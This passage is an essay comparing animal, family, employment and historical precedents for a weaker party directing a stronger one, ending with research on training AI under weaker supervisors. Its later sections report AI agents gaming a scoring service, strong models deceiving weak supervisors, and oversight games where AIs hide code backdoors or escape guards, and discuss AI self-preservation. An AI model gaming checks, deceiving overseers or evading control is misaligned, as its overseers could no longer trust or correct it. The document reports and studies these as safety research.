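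Cormorants fish without leashes on Poyang Lake in southern China, according to Tadokoro's (2016) review of Uda's book *鵜飼いと現代中国* ("Cormorant fishing and modern China"). A boat drags about 20 metres of iron wire underwater to frighten the fish, and the cormorants swim behind it and catch them. Fishermen in a following boat scoop up any bird that has swallowed a fish and make it cough the fish up.

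At about two months old, a young cormorant goes out on the boat's perch, and the fishermen wait for it to enter the water by itself. Over twelve weeks, Uda measured how far the young birds went from the boat. They gradually went further while learning to follow it, and were nearly as good as adults after about three months. Fishermen told him that the birds learned faster before boats had engines, because the noise bothers them.

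The fishermen also strike at the birds with bamboo poles, which puzzled Uda, since an untethered bird could respond by leaving. The fishermen explained that cormorants are afraid of long, thin things, and that they use the poles to direct the birds. So the birds are unleashed but under some threat, and there is always a net nearby.

Uda looked carefully for affection between the fishermen and their birds and found little sign of it. The cormorants in the village he studied were on average only 3.4 years old, although the species normally lives about 15 years, and the fishermen brought in about 186 new ones a year. But Yuan Guosheng, another Poyang fisherman, interviewed by China Daily (2020), had fished with the oldest of his 21 birds for almost two decades. Still, Uda's evidence makes it unlikely that a close personal bond is necessary for the birds to stay. The habit of following the boat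 may be enough to keep a young bird nearby.

Chinese fishermen may be able to do without leashes because their cormorants are domesticated, because the birds grow up among boats and people from hatching, or because most belong to a different species from the Japanese birds. Chicks hatched on the Uji River, near Kyoto, could help to separate these explanations. A captive Japanese cormorant unexpectedly laid eggs there in 2014, and *What We Have Learned about the Reproductive Ecology of Japanese Cormorant* (Uda, 2022) reports that fishermen had since hatched 17 chicks and begun training for fishing without leashes. Kyoto Shimbun's *Artificially-incubated Japanese Cormorant's Fishing Debut* (2015) describes how the first of these chicks, Utti, caught fish calmly on its debut, but on a leash. If such birds learn to fish without leashes, early rearing would seem to matter more than generations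 of breeding.

Not all Chinese cormorants are loose, either. Fishermen on the Li River in the 1970s tied theirs to the raft. The main arrangements are:

| Place | Origin of the birds | Restraint while fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nagara River, Japan | Wild, from Ibaraki | Leash |
| Uji River, Japan | Wild, with a few hatched in captivity | Leash; training without it has begun |
| Poyang Lake, China | Captive-bred | No leash, but poles and nets |
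| Li River, China, in the 1970s | Presumably captive-bred | Tied to the raft |

### The birds that refused an eighth dive

The best-known story about fishing cormorants comes from the Li River. In *The calculating cormorants*, Rothschild and Egremont (1979) described fishermen who loosened a bird's neck cord after it had caught seven fish, so that it could eat the eighth. After the seventh fish, a bird ignored orders and refused to dive until someone loosened the cord, even when the fisherman pushed or knocked it. Rothschild and Egremont concluded that cormorants can count up to seven.

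In *Counting Cormorants*, Shawcross (2015) quotes this passage and doubts the conclusion, because a bird could learn a routine of seven without being able to count anything else. The bird might instead go by how tired it is or how wet its feathers are after several dives. It might also notice the fisherman getting ready to loosen the cord, as the horse Clever Hans picked up cues from the people who were counting for him. To test this, a fisherman could change the number to five for one group of birds and nine for another, and have someone who did not know the number give the orders.

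The observation is also less certain than its fame suggests. The passage doesn't include how many birds refused or how often. It cites similar observations from 1914 by Valentine Wyndham-Quin, but he was Egremont's father, so they are not quite independent support. When Rothschild returned to China in May 1979, the river was badly polluted and she found nobody fishing with cormorants.

If the refusals happened as described, they matter here whether or not the birds were counting. A bird tied to a raft could not leave, but it could stop working, and pushing it did not help. Fishermen had to let it eat as usual to get any more fish. A learned expectation would be enough to explain this, even if the bird had no idea of fairness or of a bargain. A hungry bird that always gets to eat at a certain point may stop making an effort when the food does not come.

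Fishermen elsewhere reward their birds more often. The photo caption *Cormorant fishing* describes Yang Yizhu, a fisherman on Erhai Lake in south-western China, who gives his birds some fish after each catch but never enough to satisfy them. This is much the same principle as flying weight in falconry.

### Honeyguides, which nobody keeps

Greater honeyguides are wild African birds that lead people to bees' nests. The birds eat beeswax but have trouble getting into the nests. People can open a nest with smoke and an axe but may not know where to find one. Nobody captures or trains honeyguides, and young birds cannot learn to guide from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other species' nests. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey-hunters call the birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg tested this call in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human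 mutualism* (2016) by walking through the bush with honey-hunters while playing either the call or control sounds. Compared with the control sounds, the call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of being shown a bees' nest from 16% to 54%. The birds respond to a human signal that usually leads to wax, and people get this cooperation without being able to force it.

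### Cooperation that depends on the offer

Honeyguides, hawks and cormorants all wanted food before they met people. People have arranged things so that the bird gets more of what it already wants by working with them, or at least seems to. They have not made a hawk care whether the falconer eats, or a cormorant care whether the fisherman sells his catch. The bird does what people want as long as the offer is good enough, and a hawk that begins to hunt for itself still has the same aim. Bradshaw's heavy hawks may be an exception, if they really had come to value his company.

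A falconer with a good dog helps a hawk find more rabbits, so a hawk that fully understood this would still have a reason to stay. But handlers also create some of the birds' need for them. The falconer keeps the hawk underweight so that a scrap of meat looks attractive, and the fisherman ties a cord around the cormorant's neck so that it cannot eat what it catches. A hawk that understood why it was kept hungry could catch a rabbit, eat all of it and leave. A cormorant would have a harder time, because it would also need to get the cord off.

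Even an honest offer loses its value if the other party stops needing it. Falconers make their birds better hunters by flying them, so successful training makes a bird less dependent on its falconer. Hawks don't seem to realize this, or at least not often enough to discourage falconers. A more capable partner presumably would, and a honeyguide that could open bees' nests by itself would have little reason to call people.

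## Infants, employers and others who direct someone more capable

A honeyguide leads people to a bees' nest because it gets wax in return. A newborn baby has nothing to trade and cannot force anyone to help, yet adults get up at night to feed it. Several writers on AI have looked for a precedent in human relationships like this one, because in them the person in charge is not always the better reasoner.

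### Hinton's mother and baby

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that Hinton was arguing against companies that plan to keep AI submissive. He expects much smarter systems to get around such controls, so he wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into them. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'* quotes him as saying that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". His reason, quoted by Boran (2026) in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, is that you can fire an assistant but not your mother. That reason also counts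 against his proposal, since people would be unable to fire an AI mother that turned out badly.

Hinton has since put the general claim in different ways. On a podcast in 2026, he asked the host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many examples he knew of a much smarter thing controlled by a much less smart one, and Kantrowitz said "Zero", according to the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. In Toronto that November, Hinton compared a person supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said there are "not many examples in nature" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), which is easier to defend than "only one".

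The word "controlled" overstates a baby's power over its mother. The baby can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it is vaccinated, even when it objects.

### Crying, hormones and attachment

Crying works by negative reinforcement, like a rider's reins. The parent tries feeding, changing and rocking until the noise stops. The baby doesn't plan this, but its timing is usually good, because it stops crying when it is no longer hungry.

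Crying is also hard to ignore. In a University of Toronto experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Executive Power in the Nursery*, adults concentrated less well on a mental task after hearing a baby cry than after hearing one laugh.

Hormones seem to make parents more responsive. Robert Froemke of New York University and his colleagues put oxytocin into the left auditory cortex, which processes sound, of female mice that had never had pups. Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and bonding. According to Science News' *How baby cries bore into mom's brain*, the mice then began to fetch another mother's pups, as experienced mothers do. A cry may therefore release a hormone that makes the mother better at recognising the next cry. It is less certain how closely human parents resemble mice in this.

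A baby could control its parents, in the sense used here, even if they responded only to stop the crying. Attachment also makes them aligned with the baby, because they want it to be well even when it makes no demands. An attached parent will, for example, check that a quiet baby is still breathing.

In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré points out that many mothers feel no immediate bond with their babies, and that research suggests they often learn to bond over time. She takes this as a reason to doubt that a maternal instinct exists. But fathers and adoptive parents become attached to babies too, so if anything the evidence suggests that strong care can develop without pregnancy.

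### How the baby's hold fails

Crying normally protects a baby, but a baby with colic may cry for hours whatever anyone does. A horse may bolt or buck under pressure that never lets up, and parents can react similarly. BrainFacts describes a hypothesis that a caregiver who cannot stop the crying unconsciously takes it as criticism, and may harm the baby instead of helping it.

Poverty has broken infants' hold on their parents much more often. The foundling hospital in Paris took in more than 6,000 abandoned babies in some years of the 1770s, and most of them died. Many of the parents were presumably attached to their babies but could not feed them. They gave the babies up because of needs the babies could do nothing about, not because they had seen through the babies' methods.

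Even healthy, prosperous parents do not want exactly what the baby wants. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in 1974 with his theory of parent-offspring conflict. Suppose a mother keeps nursing one infant, which improves its prospects by *B* but reduces those of her future children by *C*. She shares half her genes with each child, so natural selection favours a mother who stops when *C* is greater than *B*. The infant has all its own genes but shares on average only half of them with a full sibling, so for the infant the loss is only *C*/2. Selection therefore favours an infant that demands milk until *C* is greater than 2*B*. While *C* is between *B* and 2*B*, the mother does best by weaning the infant, and the infant does best by protesting.

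Trivers noted that an infant cannot take milk from its mother by force. He therefore expected infants to use psychological tactics, such as acting younger or hungrier than they are, and parents to become better at telling real need from pretence. The less capable party can influence the more capable one through signals, but only within limits, because selection also acts on the receiver.

### The baby did not make the mother

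The main weakness of Hinton's example is that evolution did the shaping, not the baby. Over millions of years, mothers who ignored their infants left fewer descendants, and each baby inherits a cry that the adults around it already respond to.

In December 2025 Hinton said that evolution had put "a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control the mother, according to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). He added that people would build the AI mother as evolution built human ones. Under his plan, then, people would have to do evolution's work before they could take the baby's place, and the example of the baby doesn't show them how. According to Egan, Hinton acknowledged that it isn't clear to him how to do it technically.

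Evolution shows that a process with no intelligence can produce a very intelligent creature that cares about a helpless one. But it did this through natural selection, in which countless mothers failed to raise their young. And because evolution is not a mind, it is not a precedent for a weaker mind shaping a stronger one.

The example is stronger evidence that the arrangement could survive the more capable party understanding it. A biologist can know which hormones and selection pressures made her love her baby and still love it. Horses and hawks offer no such evidence. Hinton uses the point to argue that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its concern for people. He says most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts, or even their annoyance at crying, because they know it would be bad for the baby. He is probably right about the instincts. But plenty of parents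 would reduce the annoyance for a night, especially if somebody else was listening for the baby. An AI might likewise keep its general concern for people while removing whatever made their complaints hard to ignore.

Hinton's remedy for an AI mother that wants to harm people is other AI mothers. Human babies are in a similar position, because when a parent is dangerous, relatives, neighbours or a court as capable as the parent have to step in.

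### Replies to Hinton

Some of the published replies concern whether people should want to be in an infant's position. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton's framing is wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values. Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and she wants governance and accountability instead. Her criticism of the word "mother" is fair, but Hinton's argument works just as well with "parent".

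Other replies doubt that it would work. Boran reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran thinks a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. This is a good reason not to infer care from a caring manner, but it doesn't show that only biology could produce reliable care.

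*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* tries to use Hinton's own reasoning against him. Hinton thinks any capable AI will work out that it must survive to achieve its goals. The essay argues that the AI would then have reasoned its way to self-preservation, while its concern for people would be only a trained preference, so self-preservation would win whenever the two conflicted. But on Hinton's account, the AI wants to survive *for the sake of* its goals. If its main goal were people's welfare, it should give up its existence when that would help them, as some parents have died to save a child. The objection is stronger against an AI for which concern for people is only one of many goals.

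Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, partly agreed with Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he described the proposal as a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy, subservience to people, and simple rules such as not running anyone over. In The Decoder's account, he did not say how to ensure that the empathy a system learned would match what its designers meant by the word.

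### Parents whose children overtake them

Parents shape their children's aims, and many children become more capable than their parents. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' scores on intelligence tests had risen by about 14 points since 1932, roughly three a decade. Researchers have since found similar rises in many countries, although scores have more recently fallen in some, such as Norway.

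If IQ scores rise three points a decade, children born when their parents were 30 would average nine points more than their parents did at the same age. About two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. With a typical parent-child correlation of about 0.45, about 70% of children would outscore a given parent, compared with half if scores weren't rising. Flynn doubted that all of the gains were in intelligence, and some probably come from schooling and practice with abstract puzzles. Even so, having a more capable child is clearly common.

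These parents often pass on their religion and politics. In 2019 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,811 American teenagers and one parent of each. About 80% of evangelical Protestants' teenagers were also evangelical, and 86% of those whose parent had no religion had none either. In politics, 81% of Republican-leaning parents and 89% of Democratic-leaning ones had a teenager who leaned the same way. Some of these teenagers lived under their parents' rules and went to church because someone took them, so the figures reflect control as well as alignment.

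Adults who have left home are a better test, and adopted adults are better still because they don't share the genes of the parents who raised them. Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 on average. For most of the seven political attitudes measured, parents had influenced their children through upbringing as well as genes. Upbringing had the most influence on general political orientation and views on equality, while genes mattered most for religiousness.

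This is evidence that people can shape the aims of someone who later overtakes them, and that the effect can last for decades after the parents lose control. But none of these studies compared children who outscored their parents with children who did not. The precedent would be stronger if the abler children kept as much of their parents' religion and politics as the others did. More intelligent people tend to be slightly less religious, which hints that abler children might keep less.

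Parents also have two advantages that limit how far the precedent applies. For ten years or more, they know much more than the child about almost everything. The child is also the same kind of creature. The Kelloggs gave Gua and Donald much the same upbringing, but only Donald was born ready to pick up a language from the people around him. A parent who teaches a child to be kind can rely on a capacity to feel sorry for others that the child already has. Even then, some kind parents have cruel children. Nine points is also tiny compared with the gap that worries Yampolskiy.

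### Experts who take orders

LeCun's best-known argument compares AI to employees who are smarter than their boss. "Most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", he wrote in a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, citing the advisers of political, business and military leaders. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his argument that the smartest people do not dominate the others, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He expects AI to be smarter than people in every domain, but thinks people will design it to resemble a brilliant employee who does not want the boss's job. He still makes the comparison in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), where he predicts that "everyone is going to be a boss", managing AI agents instead of people.

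LeCun is right that less intelligent people often direct more intelligent ones. This refutes Yampolskiy's claim if we drop the word "indefinitely" and count any superiority in intelligence. But LeCun's conclusion depends on designing AI that has no wish to take over, and the example of the staff member doesn't show how to do that, because employers, as Baumann noted, have to take people as they are.

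The gap is usually narrow as well. A hospital manager knows less about surgery than the surgeons but may be just as good at general reasoning. The manager can also use the surgeons' published results and get help from people who are as capable as the surgeons. Other surgeons can give an opinion, and courts and licensing boards can deal with serious misconduct.

Voters and governments direct experts partly by choosing goals that are easier to check than the work itself. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank's economists decide what interest rate will achieve it. Few ministers could do the economists' work, but anyone can look up the inflation rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. This works well for inflation but would be much less useful for a goal like "keep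 the financial system safe", since nobody can look up how safe the system is.

### What economists' models assume

Economists call the person who gives the work the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. The agent usually knows things the principal does not, and may have different goals. Principal-agent research covers how to design pay and monitoring so that the agent does the work anyway.

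Suppose a client hires an agent who would pay $10,000 to avoid working hard on her project. The project succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't. The client cannot see how hard he works, so she promises him a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, he gets 0.8*b* − $10,000 from working hard and 0.4*b* from slacking, so he has reason to work hard only if *b* is at least $25,000. With a $25,000 bonus, he earns $20,000 on average for effort that he values at $10,000. The remaining $10,000 is an *agency rent*, the extra that a principal (here, the client) pays because she cannot see everything the agent does.

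The economist Robin Hanson used this literature in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to dispute a scenario by Paul Christiano in which some AI systems come to seek influence and learn to game whatever standards people set, until people lose control. For example, an automated corporation might run off with the money. Hanson replied that this does not fit what economists know about agency failures. In the simple case above, the client overpays the agent but does not lose her house to him.

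However, economists' models rarely include an agent who is more intelligent than the principal, rather than just better informed. Small changes in their assumptions can also change the results a great deal. The client could work out the right bonus only because she knew everything the agent might do, what it would cost him and how likely it was to succeed. Suppose he can fake success in a way she has never thought of, which costs him $2,000 and fools her 95% of the time. The same bonus now nets him an average of $21,750 for faking, compared with $10,000 for honest hard work.

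The models also usually assume that someone will enforce the contract. That is reasonable for an architect or an accountant, but Christiano's scenario involves agents that courts might be unable to restrain. So the literature doesn't show that more capable agents are dangerous, but it gives little reason to think they are safe.

Some researchers still think principal-agent theory is the right framework for AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals are a case of hidden information and misaligned aims, for which economists already have terms and theory. The framework may help designers find weak points in a system of many agents, but the principal still needs to know what the agent could do.

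### The sultan's slave soldiers

Medieval Muslim rulers tried to raise loyal soldiers rather than just pay for loyalty. They bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppes, and trained them as soldiers called mamluks, from an Arabic word for "owned". A mamluk grew up in barracks far from his family, converted to Islam, and trained for years with other boys. He usually gained his freedom at the end, and owed his career to the master who had bought him. He had no local relatives or tribe to compete for his loyalty.

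Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought mamluks in large numbers because he distrusted his other troops. He housed his best regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile. He could have known the risk, since Turkish guards had murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861.

The Bahriyya served al-Salih well. He died in November 1249, while a French army under Louis IX was invading Egypt, and his wife Shajar al-Durr hid his death so that his army would keep fighting. In February 1250 the Bahriyya helped crush the French vanguard at Mansura. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, gave important posts to his own followers, and reportedly threatened the officers of the Bahriyya. They killed him in May. The mamluks made Shajar al-Durr ruler, and within months one of their commanders, Aybak, had married her and taken the title of sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until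 the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

As far as anyone knows, the Bahriyya stayed loyal to al-Salih until he died, so their upbringing had partly worked. But he had raised them to be loyal to him and to one another, and he needed them to be loyal to his son after his death. While he was alive, both kinds of loyalty would have led them to act in nearly the same way, so he had little chance to notice the difference.

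The mamluks had more fighting strength than their sultan but did not reason better, so the case is not direct evidence about minds more intelligent than their shapers. Unlike trained elephants, though, they could discuss their position and act together. The Bahriyya understood that the sultan's power depended on them.

Rulers, including the mamluk sultans themselves, kept buying slave soldiers for centuries, which suggests that the soldiers were often worth the risk. Historians also remember coups better than quiet years of service. But mamluks kept deposing the sons of dead sultans, so Turanshah's bad manners don't fully explain why mamluks killed him.

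### Cuckoos and the birds that feed them

LeCun finds it encouraging that parental instincts make people and many other animals want to look after helpless creatures of other species. Cuckoos exploit these instincts. A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick hatches early, pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest, and is soon several times heavier than the adults that feed it.

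A young cuckoo needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, and it gets that food largely through its calls. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that a single cuckoo chick begs so fast that it sounds like a nest full of warbler chicks. When they put a blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size into warblers' nests, the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, so size alone was not enough. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers brought as much as they would for a cuckoo.

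A newly hatched cuckoo is blind and cannot fly or feed itself, yet it directs adults that can see, fly and find food. Warblers already try to raise whatever is begging in their nest, and the cuckoo's ancestors evolved a signal that exploits this without changing what the warblers want. Hosts also evolve defences. Many throw out eggs that look wrong, and superb fairy-wrens in Australia sometimes abandon a cuckoo chick.

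A warbler that understood it was feeding a cuckoo would presumably stop at once, whereas a human mother who understands how her hormones influence her usually keeps looking after her baby. The difference is that the mother's response, unlike the warbler's, serves something she cares about.

### Direction and the shaping of aims

Of the claims that people make with the phrase "no precedent", the one about directing a stronger party fails easily here. The one about shaping its aims is harder to refute:

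| Less and more capable party | What the more capable one is better at | What the arrangement rests on | Did the less capable one shape the other's aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and parent | Almost everything | Crying and attachment | No, evolution did |
| Parent and abler child | General reasoning, eventually | Upbringing and a shared nature | Partly, while still ahead |
| Employer and expert | Specialised judgement | Pay, reputation and other experts | Very little |
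| Sultan and mamluks | Fighting | Upbringing and favours | Yes, but the loyalty was to him personally |
| Cuckoo chick and warbler | Flying and finding food | A begging call | No |

In both cases where one party shaped the other's aims, the shaping began when the other was a child. Al-Salih's mamluks were boys when their training started, and parents have their children to themselves for about the first decade. None of these cases shows a less intelligent mind changing the aims of a more intelligent one that was already fully formed when they met.

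A parent who raises an abler child starts shaping the child while the parent is still the more capable of the two. Parents can also watch the child's character for years before the child overtakes them, although teenagers can hide things even from people who have known them all their lives.

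## Training AI models with supervisors weaker than they are

The parents and sultans who shaped someone more capable than themselves started with a child. AI researchers have tried the harder task of training a model that is already more capable than its supervisor. In their small-scale experiments, a weak AI model stands in for people and a stronger one for a future AI that people can't keep up with.

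Language models get most of their abilities from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then *fine-tune* them, or train them further on a much smaller set of examples. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better, which they may not be able to do if the answer is a million lines of complicated code.

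### A small model labels data for a larger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the experiment that most later work builds on. They worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they did the following:

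1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score was the ceiling.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

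PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 74% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 14 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.7. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though they were trained to match their supervisors' labels. This result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Similarly, APOPO's rats could already smell tuberculosis, so they could find cases their teachers had missed.

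How much of the gap the students recovered depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | For the largest student, about 25% with the smallest supervisor; often over 50% with better ones | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Almost nothing with the smallest supervisors; over 40% when the models were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
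| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10–20 points more |

The poor result in the last row matters most for alignment because predicting people's preferences is a central step in training chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback will probably work badly on models far more capable than people, unless researchers find better methods.

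A different method helped most with each task. For chess, it was training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, instead of having the weakest model train the strongest directly. Chaining did little for the language tasks and nothing for predicting preferences. For preferences, it helped to train the student model on the chatbot answers first, without labels showing which ones people liked.

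The method behind the figure of nearly 80% rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. This makes sense when the student is more likely than its supervisor to be right about the facts, just as a blind person wants a guide dog to overrule them when a car is coming. It would be much less desirable if the two differed on what the student should be trying to do, since the same person doesn't want the dog to decide where they are going.

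### Why the results may be too optimistic

One of the two main reasons Burns and colleagues give to expect more trouble with superhuman models is that these models may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily. The students in their experiments were surprisingly bad at copying mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from what people write. They could then learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give, even when they have a better one. There were signs of this in the experiments too. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students' accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data, as they began to pick up the supervisor's errors.

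The other reason is that the students' pretraining text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks. A weak supervisor may easily bring out an ability that appears thousands of times in that text, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

PGR can also be high when the student has learned very little. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher got 43.1% of general-knowledge questions right, and a much larger student got 73.8% right before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, the student scored 74.7%, while a copy fine-tuned on correct labels scored 81.2%. Burns and colleagues' formula would give a PGR of 83%, even though the student gained less than one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the student's own starting score, which gives 12%.

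They then recovered nearly all of the improvement by filtering the teacher's labels. They trained a small network to estimate, from the activity inside the teacher, whether each label was right, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. The same student now scored 80.9%. In five of eight teacher-student pairs tested on general knowledge, there was no significant difference between training on filtered labels and training on correct ones. The filtered labels were better in one pair and worse in two.

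This comes close to solving the problem that Burns and colleagues posed, but the filter has to learn from correct answers to similar questions. It works less well when the form of the task changes, for instance from multiple choice to chess. So somebody still has to know some of the answers, as APOPO does for the known samples it gives its rats.

### AI agents take up the problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The weak supervisor and the student were two small, freely available models, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

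Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. However, when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, performance improved by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited attempts to a service that scored them against those labels. The 0.97 is therefore the best result from many attempts that those labels helped guide. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such service, at least for questions they could not answer themselves.

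Some agents also cheated. They had been asked to improve a method of supervising AI, but they found ways to raise the score without improving the method. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In programming, another ran the code it was meant to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

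A later study from Anthropic comes closer to a weaker mind shaping a stronger one's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could create training examples but could not invent new training methods. An automated audit scored each attempt by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of some 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

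This is an impressive result for a weaker model, but Sonnet was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 to Opus's 158 on an index of general capability. The early version of Opus had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours that Sonnet was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

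### Students with a reason to mislead

Most of these experiments test what happens when the supervisor gets some labels wrong and the student gains nothing by fooling it. Yampolskiy and others worry more about a student that has its own aims and can identify what its supervisor can't check.

Some researchers have looked for signs of deception in weak-to-strong training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, in which strong models behaved as their weak supervisors expected but misbehaved in areas the supervisors could not judge. The problem grew with the capability gap. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) counts cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is unsure. Both call this deception, but a model can be confidently wrong without meaning to mislead anyone. These cases are better evidence of what a weak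 supervisor cannot judge than of whether a strong model would exploit it.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) tests whether a weaker model trained to be honest can make stronger models deceive less under pressure. The weaker model corrects the stronger models' own output word by word. This is closer to shaping a model's aims than labelling chess moves is, though a model might learn to be honest only in situations like those in training.

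Other researchers tell the stronger model to win. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a supervisor judge work that it could not do or check unaided. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated 400 points above another should win about ten of every eleven votes between them.

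From the results, they estimated how often a guard would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
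| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, much like the chain Burns and colleagues used for chess. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the guard has the advantage over an equally capable opponent, but that a single step is generally best when the opponent has the advantage.

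The percentages are quite uncertain because they come from lines fitted to the results. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest opponents won barely half the time against the weakest guards, so the estimate of 10% presumably relies on extending the lines to stronger models. Greater ability also didn't always help the opponent. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often but hid them no better. More capable debaters were no more persuasive, while more capable judges were harder to fool. The games were also simple, and the opponents were playing a part, so they may have tried less hard or less cleverly than a model with something at stake.

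Engels and colleagues also show how repeated risks add up. If each new generation of AI carries the same probability *p* that people permanently lose control, the chance that they still have control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per generation, that chance falls to a half after 69 generations. This supports Yampolskiy's point about staying in charge *indefinitely*, but only if the risk stays the same. If it started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never reach 2%.

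### Models that outdo their trainers

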